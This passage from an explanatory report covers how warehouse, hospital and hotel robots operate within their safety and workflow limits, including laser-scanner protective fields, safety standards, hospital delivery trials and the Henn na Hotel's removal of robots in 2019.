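| More than 500 mm on both sides and ahead | Active | The robot's rated speed | Operating zone |
| 100 to 500 mm on one side | Active | 1.2 m/s | Operating hazard zone |
| More than 500 mm on both sides and ahead | Muted | 0.3 m/s | Operating hazard zone |

A person needs roughly 500 mm to stand beside a passing robot without getting crushed. Pilz gives the example of a robot that meets a worker in an aisle. If there is room to pass with 500 mm to spare on each side, the robot can steer around the worker, though it may have to slow down and use a smaller protective field. If passing would bring it closer than that to the wall, the operator has to declare that side of the aisle an operating hazard zone, put up warnings and limit the robot to 1.2 m/s. If the operator hasn't done this, the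 robot has to wait. The software that plans the detour is not safety-rated, so the scanner has to remain active throughout.

Muting a robot's laser scanner, which switches off its protection, is safe only in certain places. If the robot's software wrongly locates it at a dock, it could mute the scanner in the middle of an aisle. Pepperl+Fuchs, a sensor manufacturer, says the standards therefore require a robot to establish its position with high reliability before it switches off protection at transfer points, gates and narrow aisles. A robot vacuum with a misplaced no-go zone has a similar fault, but it still has an independent cliff sensor.

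Instead of muting the protective field, designers can shape it around the equipment. *Abschnitt 5.5*, a German guide to workplace safety, describes this for cars that transfer goods between conveyors. The field must reach at least 100 mm under the conveyor so that there is no unmonitored gap for someone's feet. If the car stops for an obstacle, a person must find and remove the cause before restarting it by hand.

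Installers don't always set the fields correctly. *Using laser scanners* (DGUV, 2015) describes a study by the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, which looked at scanners at transfer stations and on trucks in narrow aisles. The institute found that installers often ignored the manufacturers' instructions to add a safety margin, or poorly understood how scanners work. DGUV gives no figures for how common these problems were.

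Leaving out the margin is tempting in practice because a scanner's measurements are least precise at the edge of its field, and a field that extends too close to a rack can make the robot stop at random. Shortening the field prevents these stops but also removes the protection. Some owners of robot vacuums similarly tape over the cliff sensors to prevent unwanted stops.

### Objects above and below the beam

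Because the scanner monitors a single plane, its height determines which objects it detects. *Safe Control of Manufacturing Vehicles Research Towards Standard Test Methods* (Bostelman, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes a test vehicle with a scanner 10 cm above the floor. At that height the beam hits a standing person's ankles or the body of someone lying down, but it passes under a tabletop and over a cable.

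Forklifts are a particular problem because a robot's laser can miss their forks. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Set of Objects used with A-UGVs* (2022), which describes common obstacles for testing driverless vehicles, includes forks 1.1 metres long and 5 cm thick. A beam 10 cm above the floor would pass over these forks when they are on the floor and under them when they are raised. The robot in the earlier example, travelling at 1.5 m/s with a 2.1-metre field, would not detect a parked forklift until its body entered the field. The tips of the forks would then be less than a metre away, and the robot would reach them at about 1.3 m/s.

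The robot's own load can cause a similar problem. If a box sticks out 30 cm past the front of the robot and the installer measured the protective field from the chassis, the box uses up the whole 20 cm margin. The box would then hit a stationary person at about 0.45 m/s.

A horizontal beam also passes over the edge of a loading dock or the top of a staircase and misses the drop. ASTM's (2019) method for describing obstacles leaves out holes. A laser can detect drops, however. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) reports that a cleaning robot tested in a pedestrian underpass in Ulm, Germany, detected the edge of a staircase with its laser scanner and stopped. That scanner presumably covered the floor as well as objects ahead.

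Laser scanners have trouble with some materials at any height. Clear glass lets most of the beam through, and a polished surface can reflect it away from the scanner. When Bostelman and colleagues drove their vehicle towards a shiny metal plate, false readings from the scanner made the plate seem much closer than it was, and the vehicle repeatedly stopped and started. Manufacturers told them that strong reflections blind the scanner, and that standards require it to shut down when this happens. Shutting down is inconvenient but safe. A thin reflective object may be worse because the scanner may miss it. The researchers in Germany chose a chrome pipe 11 mm across, representing the leg of a charcoal grill, as a test object because even safety scanners have difficulty detecting one.

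Many robots have extra sensors to cover these gaps. The *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment* (2024) lists models that combine laser scanners with 3D depth cameras, proximity sensors or detectors for low obstacles. Depth cameras can detect a tabletop or a raised fork, but many are not safety-rated. In the German tests, a litter-picking robot's camera usually detected the test objects but missed the grill leg. The camera had no safety rating, so the robot's certified collision protection was still its bumper.

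### People stepping in from the side

A person who walks out from behind a rack may enter the protective field close to the robot, leaving it too little room to stop. Bostelman and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reproduced this by pulling test objects on a sled across the path of a moving vehicle. They timed the sled so that each object entered the vehicle's 2-metre stop zone from the side.

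When the vehicle made an emergency stop, it always stopped past the line the object had crossed, so it would have hit a person standing there. The vehicle had no mechanical brake and coasted to a halt, so this result is worse than it would be for many commercial robots. It stopped sooner when the controls actively slowed it. The vehicle's position data were also off by half a metre on average, so the team couldn't always tell whether an object was already inside the stop zone when the scanner detected it.

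The American safety standard for driverless industrial vehicles, B56.5, had an exception for pedestrians who step out within a vehicle's stopping distance, because braking can't prevent a collision then. ISO 3691-4 has a similar limit. Both limits are physically reasonable, but warehouses have many blind corners, and the standards leave much of the problem to whoever lays out the site.

The simplest solution is to slow the robot down. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 1 m/s², a robot moving at 1 m/s can stop in 1 metre. At 1.5 m/s, it would still be moving at about 1.3 m/s when it hit a person who had appeared 1 metre ahead. Pilz lists corners among the danger spots operators should look for. Operators can set a lower speed near them or move racks back to give the scanner a longer view.

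### Test bodies and performance levels

ISO 3691-4 requires tests for detecting people, and B56.5 has three standard test pieces. According to ASTM, they are:

- a matt black cylinder 200 mm in diameter and 600 mm long, lying on its side to represent a person's torso;
- a matt black upright cylinder 70 mm in diameter and 400 mm high, representing a leg;
- a polished metal plate half a metre square, representing flat, shiny objects such as boxes and doors.

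The upright cylinder has the same dimensions as the one for non-contact sensors on robotic mowers. The lying cylinder is only 200 mm high, which helps explain why scanners are so close to the floor. Bostelman, Hong and Eastman report in *Safety and Performance Standard Developments for Automated Guided Vehicles* that the committee has considered adding a human-shaped test piece.

None of the three pieces represents a child. That makes sense in a warehouse, but similar scanners also work in public places. The German researchers made their own models of a hiking pole and of a five-year-old, standing and squatting, because existing test objects represented only adult legs.

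Detecting the test pieces shows that the scanner can work, while its performance level indicates how rarely the safety function should fail. The levels run from a, the least reliable, to e. Level d means an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to protect anyone. If the safety function only just met level d, a fleet of 100 robots that each run 6,000 hours a year could have one such failure about every 20 months. The failure would injure someone only if a person was in the robot's way before anyone noticed the fault.

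In the 2020 edition of ISO 3691-4, braking, emergency stopping and detecting people all had to reach performance level d. Detecting excessive speed had to reach level c, and handling loads level b, although Pilz warns that a heavy or unstable load may need a higher level. TÜV Rheinland points out that steering had no required level. The older European standard only required the sensor to produce a signal that enabled the truck to stop. The ISO standard requires the truck to stop before contact, so a manufacturer has to assess the scanner and brakes together.

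ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023) replaced that edition and added requirements. It does not cover the additional hazards of trucks in public zones, which are open to untrained people. For those hazards it refers readers to the service-robot standard, ISO 13482, but the draft second edition of that standard excludes these trucks. As a result, neither standard might fully cover a warehouse robot used in a shopping centre.

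### A written operating envelope

Warehouse robots come closer than most products in this field to having written operating limits. The American standard R15.08 requires the manufacturer to document a "specified operating environment" in which the robot's risk is acceptable, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). The standard assumes that people around the robot have had training.

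R15.08 has three parts, for the three parties involved:

- Part 1 covers the manufacturer. It dates from 2020, and its publisher reaffirmed it in 2026 with no technical changes.
- Part 2, from 2023, covers the company that adapts the robots to a site and sets them up as a fleet.
- Part 3 covers the warehouse that uses them.

A3, the industry association that publishes the standard, released Part 3 in April 2026 (A3, 2026). It covers managing changes to the robots and to the "current operating environment". This is useful because a warehouse can gradually change until it no longer matches the environment the manufacturer specified. If somebody adds a rack at a corner, or a new supplier sends goods on longer pallets, the fields that an installer set correctly two years earlier can be too short or in the wrong place.

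### Fenced and shared warehouses

A warehouse can avoid most of these problems by keeping people away from the robots. *Modelling of Ultrawideband Propagation Scenarios for Safe Human-Robot Interaction in Warehouse Environment* (2020) calls complete separation by fences or laser barriers the most straightforward way to keep people safe. Amazon's early warehouse robots, which it acquired by buying Kiva Systems in 2012, carried shelves inside a fenced area, and workers picked the goods at stations along its edge.

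ISO defines a confined zone as an enclosed area meant to keep everyone out, and a restricted zone as one that only authorised people may enter. Robots in a confined zone can travel close together without stopping for pedestrians. The danger is instead at the gate, because someone has to go in when a robot breaks down or drops a box, and the robots nearby must then stop or stay away.

Some warehouses let people in without relying only on scanners. *Implementation of Augmented Reality in Autonomous Warehouses* (2018) describes a system in which planning software keeps the robots away from workers. As a backup, each worker wears a vest that measures the distance to nearby robots and slows any within 8 to 10 metres. That range is several times the length of the protective field in the earlier example, and radio signals can reach around some racks that block a laser. But the backup protects only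 people wearing a working vest, so a visitor without one depends on the planning software.

In a fully shared warehouse, each robot has to detect people for itself, and a longer slowdown distance is not always safer. Zhang and colleagues simulated a warehouse with 15 robots and nine workers in which each robot slowed from 1 to 0.5 m/s whenever anything came within a set distance. The distance with the best safety score was 3 metres when orders arrived every 50 seconds and 4.5 metres when they arrived every 15 seconds. A distance of 1 metre gave the fastest deliveries in both cases. At 5 metres, the robots kept up with orders at the slower rate but fell steadily behind at the faster one. The safety score measured only how close robots came to workers, so these results don't predict injuries.

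Accident figures for vehicles with drivers show why it matters to keep vehicles and people apart. According to figures cited by Bostelman and colleagues, 80% of forklift accidents involve pedestrians, and one such accident happens every three days on average. These figures don't show whether robots with scanners are safer than forklifts. Comparing them would require counts of collisions and near misses, the hours each kind of vehicle worked, and how many people were nearby.

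A warehouse's total injury rate would be a poor substitute for that count because it includes injuries that protective fields do not affect. Robots that bring shelves to workers can increase the number of items each person lifts in an hour, which could cause back and shoulder injuries without any robot touching anyone. Changes to work quotas, breaks or shelf height might reduce these injuries.

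## Fixed routes, lifts and ward routines of hospital delivery robots

Hospital delivery robots share corridors and lifts with patients, visitors and staff, so hospitals can't fence them off as warehouses can. They carry medicines, laboratory samples, meals and linen along routes stored in advance. They depend on the building's systems to open doors and send lifts, and on people to load and unload them.

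### HelpMate, TUG and Moxi

Transitions Research Corporation of Danbury, Connecticut, developed HelpMate, an early hospital delivery robot, with support from seven NASA small-business research awards over ten years. The company renamed itself HelpMate Robotics in 1997, and two years later Pyxis, part of the healthcare company Cardinal Health, bought its assets. Hospitals used the robots for errands that would otherwise have interrupted staff's regular work, such as taking a late meal to a patient who had been away for a test. Relias Media's *Automatic couriers revolutionize material transport at U.S. hospitals* put the price of a complete system at about $100,000 and the rental rate at $5.50 an hour. Renting one around the clock would have cost as much as buying it after about 25 months.

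TUG, from the American company Aethon, does similar work. *Advancing healthcare through mobile collaboration*, a survey of nursing robots, describes 25 TUGs carrying medicines, samples and food at the University of California, San Francisco Medical Center.

Moxi, a newer robot from Diligent Robotics, fetches and carries items but does no nursing. In January 2026, Serve Robotics (2026), a sidewalk delivery robot company, announced that it would buy Diligent. Serve said nearly 100 Moxi robots had made over 1.25 million deliveries in more than 25 hospitals, and it expected annual sales of $200,000 to $400,000 per hospital. With about four robots in each hospital, that is $50,000 to $100,000 per robot per year. Serve has since completed the purchase, according to its chief executive, Kashani, in *Welcoming Diligent Robotics*. Moxi is still reaching new hospitals, including one in Odessa, Texas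 (NBC Palm Springs, *Robot Nurses Are Now on the Job at a Texas Hospital*, 2026).

### From the pharmacy to the ward

Staff have to load the robot before each delivery, so the delivery waits if nobody is free. The review *Use of Robots in Critical Care* summarises a trial of TUG in which a pharmacy worker called the robot, entered the order of its stops and loaded it. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that carry four boxes each at Qilu Hospital in Qingdao, China. Staff there put each ward's infusion bags in a separate box and choose the destination on a screen.

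The robot then follows a stored map, much as a robot vacuum does, but the hospital or installer decides which corridors it may use. The robots in Qingdao follow preprogrammed routes. When building work closes a corridor, someone has to change the map, or the robot may keep trying to use that corridor.

*JekyllBot:5 flaws allow hacking TUG autonomous mobile robots in hospitals* (Paganini, 2022) reports that TUG communicates with automatic doors, lifts and fire alarms over Wi-Fi. The fire-alarm connection presumably lets the hospital keep robots out of the way during an evacuation. A robot without an arm can't open an ordinary door, and it can't get through an automatic one if the sensor is broken. Nurses at the American hospital group ChristianaCare observed 89 Moxi deliveries, and *Charting nurse led innovation* reports that door sensors and lift access could determine whether the service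 succeeded or failed.

To change floors, the robot sends a request to the lift's control system. The lift has to come to the right floor, hold its doors open while the robot drives in, and hold them again at the destination. The robot must also switch to the map of the new floor. If it misses the doors, or a bed already fills the lift, it has to wait and send another request. At Danbury Hospital in Connecticut, signs on the service lifts read "Robot Has Priority".

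Connecting Diligent's Moxi robot to hospital lifts has taken work, although it may need no new wiring. Diligent's chief executive, Andrea Thomaz, told Proof News for *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* that an early customer had helped the company "refine elevator integration". In *Care is a team effort*, Diligent advertises Moxi as needing "no infrastructure buildout", only the hospital's existing Wi-Fi.

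When the robot arrives, a member of staff has to notice it, unlock the right compartment and take the goods out. In Qingdao, only designated staff from a department can open its box. UT Southwestern, a medical centre in Dallas, keeps patients and visitors out of Moxi's three drawers in the same way. The locks protect the medicines, but they also prevent a passing porter from emptying the robot. Until the right person comes, the robot waits in the corridor and can't take another job.

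After unloading, the robot goes back to charge or collect its next load, and some robots need cleaning first. If the robot leaves its path or breaks down, or if a lift is faulty, the Qingdao hospital immediately switches to delivery by hand. Xu and colleagues report no robot incidents in the first three months, so the hospital has had little chance to test this plan in practice.

### Lift queues and staff time

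Two Polish engineers, Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, simulated these steps with 33,079 real transport requests from the University Medical Center Freiburg in Germany. Lifts were part of 88.2% of the routes. The median route was 298 metres long, with one lift ride across two floors. In the simulation the robot travels at 54 metres per minute, and a lift ride takes 2.2 minutes plus 0.25 minutes per floor. The journey time for a route with these median values is therefore

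298/54 + 2.2 + 2 × 0.25 = 8.2 minutes

The lift accounts for a third of this time, even with no queue. Driving twice as fast would save 2.8 minutes, but a slightly longer wait for the lift would cancel that saving.

Queues form quickly when other people use the lifts. With two lifts and no other passengers, human porters were late with 6.5% of deliveries. Twelve passenger requests an hour raised this to 33%, and adding two robots raised it to 35%. In a version of the hospital where every journey needed a lift, the average wait rose from 5.7 minutes without robots to 9.2 minutes with four. Robots can also queue for chargers. A robot with a 4 kWh battery needs over three hours to recharge from 25% on a 1 kW charger, and when six such robots shared one charger, they waited about eight hours on average.

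In the simulation, the robots stopped reducing lateness once the time porters spent helping them was counted. An early version counted no porter time for loading and unloading the robots, and two robots reduced lateness in 99% of runs. Siwek and Świetlicka then added this work, along with cleaning and rescuing robots, to the porters' shifts. In the revised model, two robots raised the share of late or incomplete deliveries from 6.6% to 7.0% overall, and from 3.8% to 4.6% for urgent deliveries. Helping the robots took 56 minutes of porters' time per 100 beds per day.

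The revised model also used a different staff roster and a different rule for sending robots, so the extra work doesn't fully explain the reversal. Porters in the new roster were busy less than half the time, so robots had little delay to remove. A short-staffed hospital might benefit more. The Freiburg data lacked deadlines, actual staffing and the contents of each delivery, so Siwek and Świetlicka had to assume them. Still, a robot that arrives when its helpers are busy has to wait for them, and a simulation that leaves this out will overstate the benefit of robots.

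### The same robot on two kinds of ward

The best-known evidence on ward routines comes from *Robots in Organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008), an ethnographic study of people at work in a hospital that used TUG. Staff in the medical units reacted very differently to the same robot than staff in the post-partum units, which care for mothers after birth.

Post-partum staff included the robot in their work and social life. One called it "my buddy", according to *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, which reproduces a New Scientist account of the study. Staff on the oncology ward found it extremely annoying. It announced its arrival aloud whether or not anyone was free to listen, and a nurse on the phone threatened to kick it in the camera if it did it again. Some staff did kick it. One staff member complained that the robot kept going instead of standing aside for patients as people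 did.

Mutlu and Forlizzi attribute the difference to the patients. Those on the medical units were sicker, so the work was more urgent and staff had less tolerance for interruptions. People and equipment filled the corridors, where the robot often broke down. Staff also felt that the robot took more effort than it saved. Boinot, in *A robot as a co-worker?*, adds that emergencies in oncology did not fit the robot's fixed hours, while the post-natal unit had a maintenance worker who was always there to load its linen.

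This last detail suggests that the post-natal unit was a better site for the robot as well as a friendlier one, with a reliable loader, predictable work and fewer obstacles. Because these advantages occurred together in one hospital, the study can't show which mattered most. Replacing the announcement with a silent message to a nurse's phone would have made the robot less irritating in oncology, but it wouldn't have cleared the corridor. Aethon was using the findings to improve TUG's design, according to *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist*, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

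Newer research also identifies pace as a barrier to using robots in nursing. For *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration*, Georgadarellis, Benjamin and colleagues (2026) watched nursing staff in a large New England hospital for 53 hours. They identified 78 barriers to using robots and similar technology, including a mismatch between the pace of the technology and the pace of the work, and concluded that robots currently suit background tasks best. However, they saw few robots in use, so most of these barriers are predictions from watching nurses work rather than observed faults in robots.

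### Blocked corridors and sabotage in a Danish basement

Clutter and resentment can stop robots even far from the wards. For *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals* (2021), Tornbjerg and Kanstrup studied a medium-sized Danish hospital that had installed mobile robots in 2016 to pull heavy carts of cutlery through its basement. In May 2020 they interviewed 26 employees, 16 of them kitchen staff, and watched two robots at work.

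The hallways were narrow and already had two marked lanes, one for pedestrians and cyclists and one for porters' trucks. Nobody had formally assigned the robots to either. The hospital and the developers then painted robot lanes at the junctions, and staff expected the robots to stay in them. But the paint did not constrain the robots, which steered around people, trucks and abandoned boxes and often drove down the middle of the hallway.

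The robots stopped when a person or object came too close. If they couldn't get past an obstacle, they waited until it was gone, sometimes until their batteries ran out. Staff didn't realise that a box left in a hallway could strand a robot this way. A tablet showed the kitchen staff where each robot was, but not what was wrong with it.

The porters gained nothing from the robots and got stuck behind them. Some turned the robots off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them. The kitchen staff, who were supposed to benefit, couldn't tell whether a robot was missing because of a technical fault or because a porter had interfered with it. Eight of the 16 were doing the robots' work themselves.

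The hospital installed the robots without first running a pilot, which would probably have revealed the problems with narrow hallways and stray boxes within days. The porters' resentment may have taken longer to build. The robots' cautious navigation protected people from collisions, but it also made the robots easy to stop for anyone who disliked them.

### What trials and withdrawals show

Robots have done better where the hospital arranged the work and the building around them. In the TUG trial, the pharmacy's average time from receiving an order to sending it out fell by 29.6%, and the hospital saved an estimated $14,100 a year. The robot didn't carry controlled drugs or medicines needed immediately. Nurses found it reliable but disliked having to sort and store the medicines, which technicians had done before, so some of the time the pharmacy saved became work for the wards. The robots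 also lost time to problems with carts and the power supply.

In Qingdao, the average time to deliver a fixed quantity of infusions fell from 103 to 70 minutes after the robots arrived, and the same seven delivery workers served 40 wards instead of 20. But the hospital changed its packing system at the same time, so that labels for each ward came out in order of location. That change alone could have sped up delivery, and the study had no comparison hospital. Xu and colleagues give the rate of delivery errors before the robots as 0.033% in their abstract and 0.33% in a table, so the improvement in accuracy is hard to judge.

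Another Chinese hospital had much less success with the same kind of load. *Application of information-intelligence technologies in pharmacy intravenous admixture services* describes two robots that a staff member operated to serve five wards in one building. The hospital had no dedicated route for robots, and the robots were far slower than people, so staff still made most deliveries by hand.

Two MultiCare hospitals in Washington State stopped using Moxi, Good Samaritan in July 2024 and Tacoma General in August 2025. Nurses told Proof News that some laboratory samples arrived too late to use, so staff had to discard them and start again, which delayed care for patients in critical condition. The nurses' accounts don't include a count of late samples, but they point to a problem that a tally of completed deliveries would miss, because a sample that arrives too late to use still counts as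 delivered. *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed* draws lessons about lift access and fitting in with existing routines.

Moxi had an easier job at UT Southwestern, where in 2023 it mainly carried portable heart monitors from a central store. A ten-minute delay may keep a nurse waiting, but it doesn't damage the monitor.

Sommer, Kasbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Potential of Assistive Robots in Clinical Nursing*, recorded 1,830 transports by nurses during a seven-day observation period in two rural Bavarian clinics. Robots would not free all the time nurses spend on transports for patient care, because some of it would go on loading, unloading and dealing with breakdowns, and the rest might come in periods too short to use. *Collaborative Robotics, Mobile Platforms, and Total Laboratory Automation in Clinical Diagnostics*, a review, warns that evidence on mobile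 robots in clinical laboratories is sparse and often comes from pilots or vendors. It does report one clear success, a Mayo Clinic pilot in which a robot carried samples between intake and sorting areas and completed every task without a human escort.

### The 2022 security flaws in TUG

Connecting robots to lifts and doors creates another way for their limits to fail. In April 2022, the security company Cynerio disclosed five flaws in the TUG system. According to the *ICS Advisory* (2022) from the US health department (HHS), they affected every version before 24 of the server that hospitals use to control the robots. Paganini reports that an attacker could have taken full control of the robots' functions or disabled the system. OECD's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Hospital Robots Expose Patient Safety and Privacy Risks* (2022) adds that an attacker could have disrupted medicine deliveries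 and seen patient data. Aethon fixed the flaws.

A broken door sensor stops robots at one door, but a fault in the central server can affect the whole fleet at once. It can also undermine limits that exist only in software, such as which corridors a robot may enter. A safety scanner wired directly to the brakes could still prevent many collisions, whoever was choosing the route, but a ward waiting for its medicines would need people ready to deliver them by hand.

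### Whether workflow belongs in the operating envelope

These problems could be seen as matters of usefulness rather than safety. A robot that nobody unloads is standing still, which is the safe state for most robots, and annoying a nurse doesn't injure anyone. An envelope that included every inconvenience would also be too long to use.

But hospital robots are meant to deliver things on time, and patients can suffer when they don't. Siwek and Świetlicka assumed that samples must arrive within 25 minutes. The median robot journey in their data takes 8.8 minutes, and loading and unloading take another 1.8, which leaves about 14 minutes for delays. The journey on the longest route takes 22.1 minutes, which leaves only about one minute, so a lift queue that would hardly matter for linen could make a blood sample late.

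A delivery robot depends on staff as much as on the network, because staff have to unload it and decide when to use it. *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care* argues that delivery robots are physically safe around people but do not understand patients' needs, so they can add to the burden on the nurse who has to schedule them.

The operational design domain (ODD) should include the parts of workflow that a hospital can measure. "Somebody can unload the robot within ten minutes, day or night" is objective enough to include, whereas "the ward is relaxed" is too subjective. The hospital could also set a maximum lift wait at the busiest hour and list the goods the robot may not carry. The TUG trial already excluded medicines that patients needed immediately, even though the robot could physically have carried them.

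The robot's operating conditions can leave out whether staff like it, provided someone watches for staff who dislike it starting to kick it or lock it in a room. The hospital would need to check the other conditions on each ward, and again whenever a ward changes its staffing or starts storing beds in the corridor.

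## Hotel robots and the Henn na Hotel's cuts of 2019

The best-known attempt to staff a hotel with robots, at the Henn na Hotel, ended in 2019 with the hotel removing more than half of them. This happened even though hotels, like hospitals, have lifts and long, level corridors, and a late delivery of towels does much less harm than a late delivery of blood samples.

The Henn na Hotel ("strange hotel"), owned by the Japanese travel company H.I.S., opened in July 2015 beside Huis Ten Bosch, a Dutch-style theme park in Sasebo, in south-western Japan. Smithsonian Magazine reported that robots ran 90% of the hotel's services, but didn't define a service. *Henn-na Hotel*, a case study by the consultancy Horwath HTL, says the company's founder, Hideo Sawada, hoped to reach about the same share across 100 hotels by 2021. The area was short of workers, and the company also expected the robots to attract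 tourists.

The Wall Street Journal first reported the cuts in *Robot Hotel Loses Love for Robots* (January 2019). The hotel started with about 80 robots and built up to 243. By the time of the report it had removed over half, many because they created work instead of saving it.

A talking assistant called Churi may account for much of that total. Horwath HTL says the hotel had put Churi in 72 rooms. Removing just over half of 243 robots means removing at least 122, so Churi could make up nearly 60% of the cuts. But the problem went beyond Churi. *Potentials and Issues of An Robot Hotel* (Kodama, 2020), a comparison of Japanese business hotels, reports that 16 types of robot went out of use, including the porters and the concierge.

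### The assistant that responded to snoring

Churi, a doll with a tulip-shaped head, could hold a simple conversation and adjust the heating and lights on spoken command. One guest, Yoshihisa Ishikawa, told The Wall Street Journal that it woke him every few hours to say it hadn't caught his request. By 6 a.m. he had worked out that his heavy snoring was triggering it, but he wasn't sure how to turn it off.

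Churi's speech recognition may not have been especially poor. If a guest snores ten times a minute for six hours and the assistant responds to three of the 3,600 snores, it has ignored 99.9% of them but still woken the guest three times. The same error rate would hardly matter in a kitchen during the day. Churi had no limit on the hours when it could respond, like the do-not-disturb period on Roborock's vacuum.

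Some guests who were awake asked Churi when the theme park opened, but it couldn't tell them, and it struggled with accents, according to South China Morning Post's *AI fail*. After an angry exchange with Churi in 2017, a guest called Atsushi Nishiguchi tried to ring reception, but his room had no phone because the hotel intended Churi to handle guests' requests. He called the hotel's main number on his mobile, and a member of staff dealt with his call.

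Leaving out the room phone was arguably a worse mistake than using a weak assistant, because guests in their rooms could request only what Churi's few functions covered. With a phone, a request that Churi couldn't handle would have delayed the guest by only a minute.

### Passports and questions at the front desk

The robots at the desk did less than their appearance suggested, giving instructions in a fixed order while the guest and a terminal did the checking in. Kodama describes a check-in at the Sasebo hotel, where guests faced a humanoid woman or a velociraptor. The guest pressed numbered buttons on the counter, and the robot responded with recorded-sounding instructions to fill in a paper form and post it in a slot. The guest then typed a name into a touch-screen terminal, which issued a key card.

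Horwath HTL says Japanese law requires hotels to copy foreign visitors' passports, and the robots couldn't do it, so a member of staff made the copies. Copying a passport takes a minute or two, but somebody has to be nearby whenever a foreign guest might arrive, so the hotel still has most of the cost of a receptionist. H.I.S. marketed the hotel to foreign tourists, which increased the number of check-ins the robots couldn't complete.

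The lobby also had a concierge robot, but it could not answer guests' questions about flight schedules and sights in nearby cities. The hotel replaced it with a person who is usually in the lobby to take questions.

The South China Morning Post reported that the hotel was also withdrawing the desk robots, because they couldn't answer questions of this kind. The Wall Street Journal reported that the hotel removed the concierge robot for that reason, and that two robot velociraptors were still at the desk with people helping them. The South China Morning Post probably conflated the concierge with the desk robots. *The hotels hiring robots to cut their wage bills* (Mark, 2026) reports that velociraptors were still greeting guests at the chain's Tokyo hotel in September 2026.

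### Luggage carriers on a hillside

Two robots carried luggage, but they could reach only about two dozen of the hotel's more than 100 rooms. They needed flat surfaces, and rain could make them malfunction on the way to the annex buildings. A guest who stayed in 2017 called them slow and noisy and said they got stuck trying to pass each other.

The site made this likely. *I spent a night at the robot hotel in Nagasaki* (Fong, 2016) describes the hotel as standing on a hill above the theme park and looking like a two-storey American motel. *HENN NA HOTEL* (Shinkenchiku, 2015), an architectural record, says the designers arranged the blocks to follow the slope, which helped to reduce construction costs. It also lists robot baggage handlers as a way to reduce labour costs. Each saving is reasonable, but building along the slope undermined the saving on labour. Kodama says the hotel and a University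 of Tokyo laboratory worked on the project for three years and designed the building with robots in mind, so the planning was not hasty.

If guests were spread evenly across the rooms, robots could have delivered bags for fewer than one in four of them. The Wall Street Journal doesn't say whether guests or staff carried the rest.

A written operational design domain for the carriers would have limited them to level floors, dry weather, and one carrier at a time in a narrow passage. The hotel could have compared these limits with the site plan and counted the reachable rooms before it bought the robots.

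Kodama cites a 2018 magazine survey of about 1,000 consumers, in which 473 liked having staff carry their luggage to the room and 78 disliked it. Fifty-one liked it when shop staff asked where they had come from, and 483 disliked it. The questions were about human staff, but the answers suggest that the hotel put a talking robot in rooms where many guests would have preferred quiet, and failed at carrying luggage, a service many guests wanted.

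### The work of keeping 243 robots running

The general manager, Takeyoshi Oe, said problems grew when the hotel added robots to entertain guests, including a troupe of human- and dog-shaped dancers in the lobby. When one guest visited in mid-2016, about half of the puppy-sized dancers seemed to be broken or need charging. Oe said the hotel increased staff overtime to handle the extra work.

Small amounts of upkeep add up across a fleet. If each robot needed five minutes of charging, cleaning or restarting a day, 80 robots would take about seven hours of staff time daily and 243 would take about 20. The Wall Street Journal doesn't report how much overtime staff worked, but one employee who had worked there for three years said the job had become easier since guests stopped calling as often for help with the robots.

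### Hotel machines with narrower jobs

The Sasebo hotel had success with one luggage machine, a large mechanical arm in the lobby that moves bags into and out of storage boxes. It handled the same guests' suitcases as the failed carriers, but it stays in one place indoors, and the boxes are always in the same positions. The comparison isn't perfect, because factories had used robot arms for decades and the arm may also have been better made.

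Hotel delivery robots have a similarly narrow job. By 2019, Yotel and Aloft hotels in the United States were using robots about 3 feet (90 cm) high to take post, toiletries and drinks to rooms. Panduro (2026) reports in *Kina åbner hotel kun med robotter som personale* that such robots are now common in hotels in many large Chinese cities. Like hospital robots, they need level floors and a connection to the lifts.

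These robots also depend on a person at each end of a delivery. When a guest rings for a toothbrush, a clerk works out what the guest wants, finds one and puts it in the robot, which needs only a room number. The guest takes the toothbrush out at the door, and is more likely to be waiting for it than a busy nurse is to be waiting for a cart of linen. The clerk also handles other requests, such as a late checkout, so the robot never has to interpret what a guest asks for.

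Restaurant tray robots divide the work in the same way. Kitchen staff load the dishes, the robot drives to a numbered table, and a waiter or the diners unload it. Some of these robots were first developed for hospitals. Panasonic's HOSPI, a hospital delivery robot, began serving drinks and clearing tables at a hotel near Tokyo's Narita Airport in 2017.

Hotels keep using these robots, which suggests that the robots are at least tolerable, but not that they save labour. Someone still has to load them, as with hospital robots, and that time reduces any saving.

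### Were the robots simply bad?

The cuts are usually blamed on the poor quality of the robots, and that is partly right. The carrier robots were slow, the dancing robots broke, and guests compared Churi unfavourably with the voice assistants Siri and Alexa. Oe said four years was old for a device like Churi, but that the hotel had to weigh the cost of frequent replacements. A current voice assistant with web access could answer most of the questions about flights and opening times that Churi and the concierge robot could not.

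It still couldn't copy a passport or bring an extra blanket. A receptionist's job is largely to do whatever guests ask, within reason, but each of these robots had a fixed list of functions. A person can handle an unexpected request by looking something up, walking to a cupboard or calling a colleague. When a request wasn't on a robot's list, someone else had to deal with it.

This mismatch makes the savings smaller than they look. Suppose guests make 100 requests a day and robots can handle 80 of them. The other 20 can come at any hour, so the hotel still needs someone available around the clock. Improving the robots to handle 90 requests would halve the remaining work but might not remove a single shift.

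Kodama similarly argues that there would probably have been no trouble if the robots had done only simple tasks. The dancers are a good counterexample, since they had one simple task and no requests to interpret, yet many were still out of action. The mismatch between jobs and functions is a good explanation for the problems with the concierge and the passport copying, and for much of Churi's trouble. The dancers' failures are better explained by ordinary upkeep, and the carriers' by a building that didn't suit them.

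### What the chain does now

The Henn na chain kept growing after the cuts. It had 13 hotels when Kodama wrote and planned to have 26 in Japan by 2022. It now has 20 in Japan, one in Seoul and one in New York, according to *Travel Tech Tokyo*, an interview with a branch manager that Tokyo's government published in Tokyo Updates.

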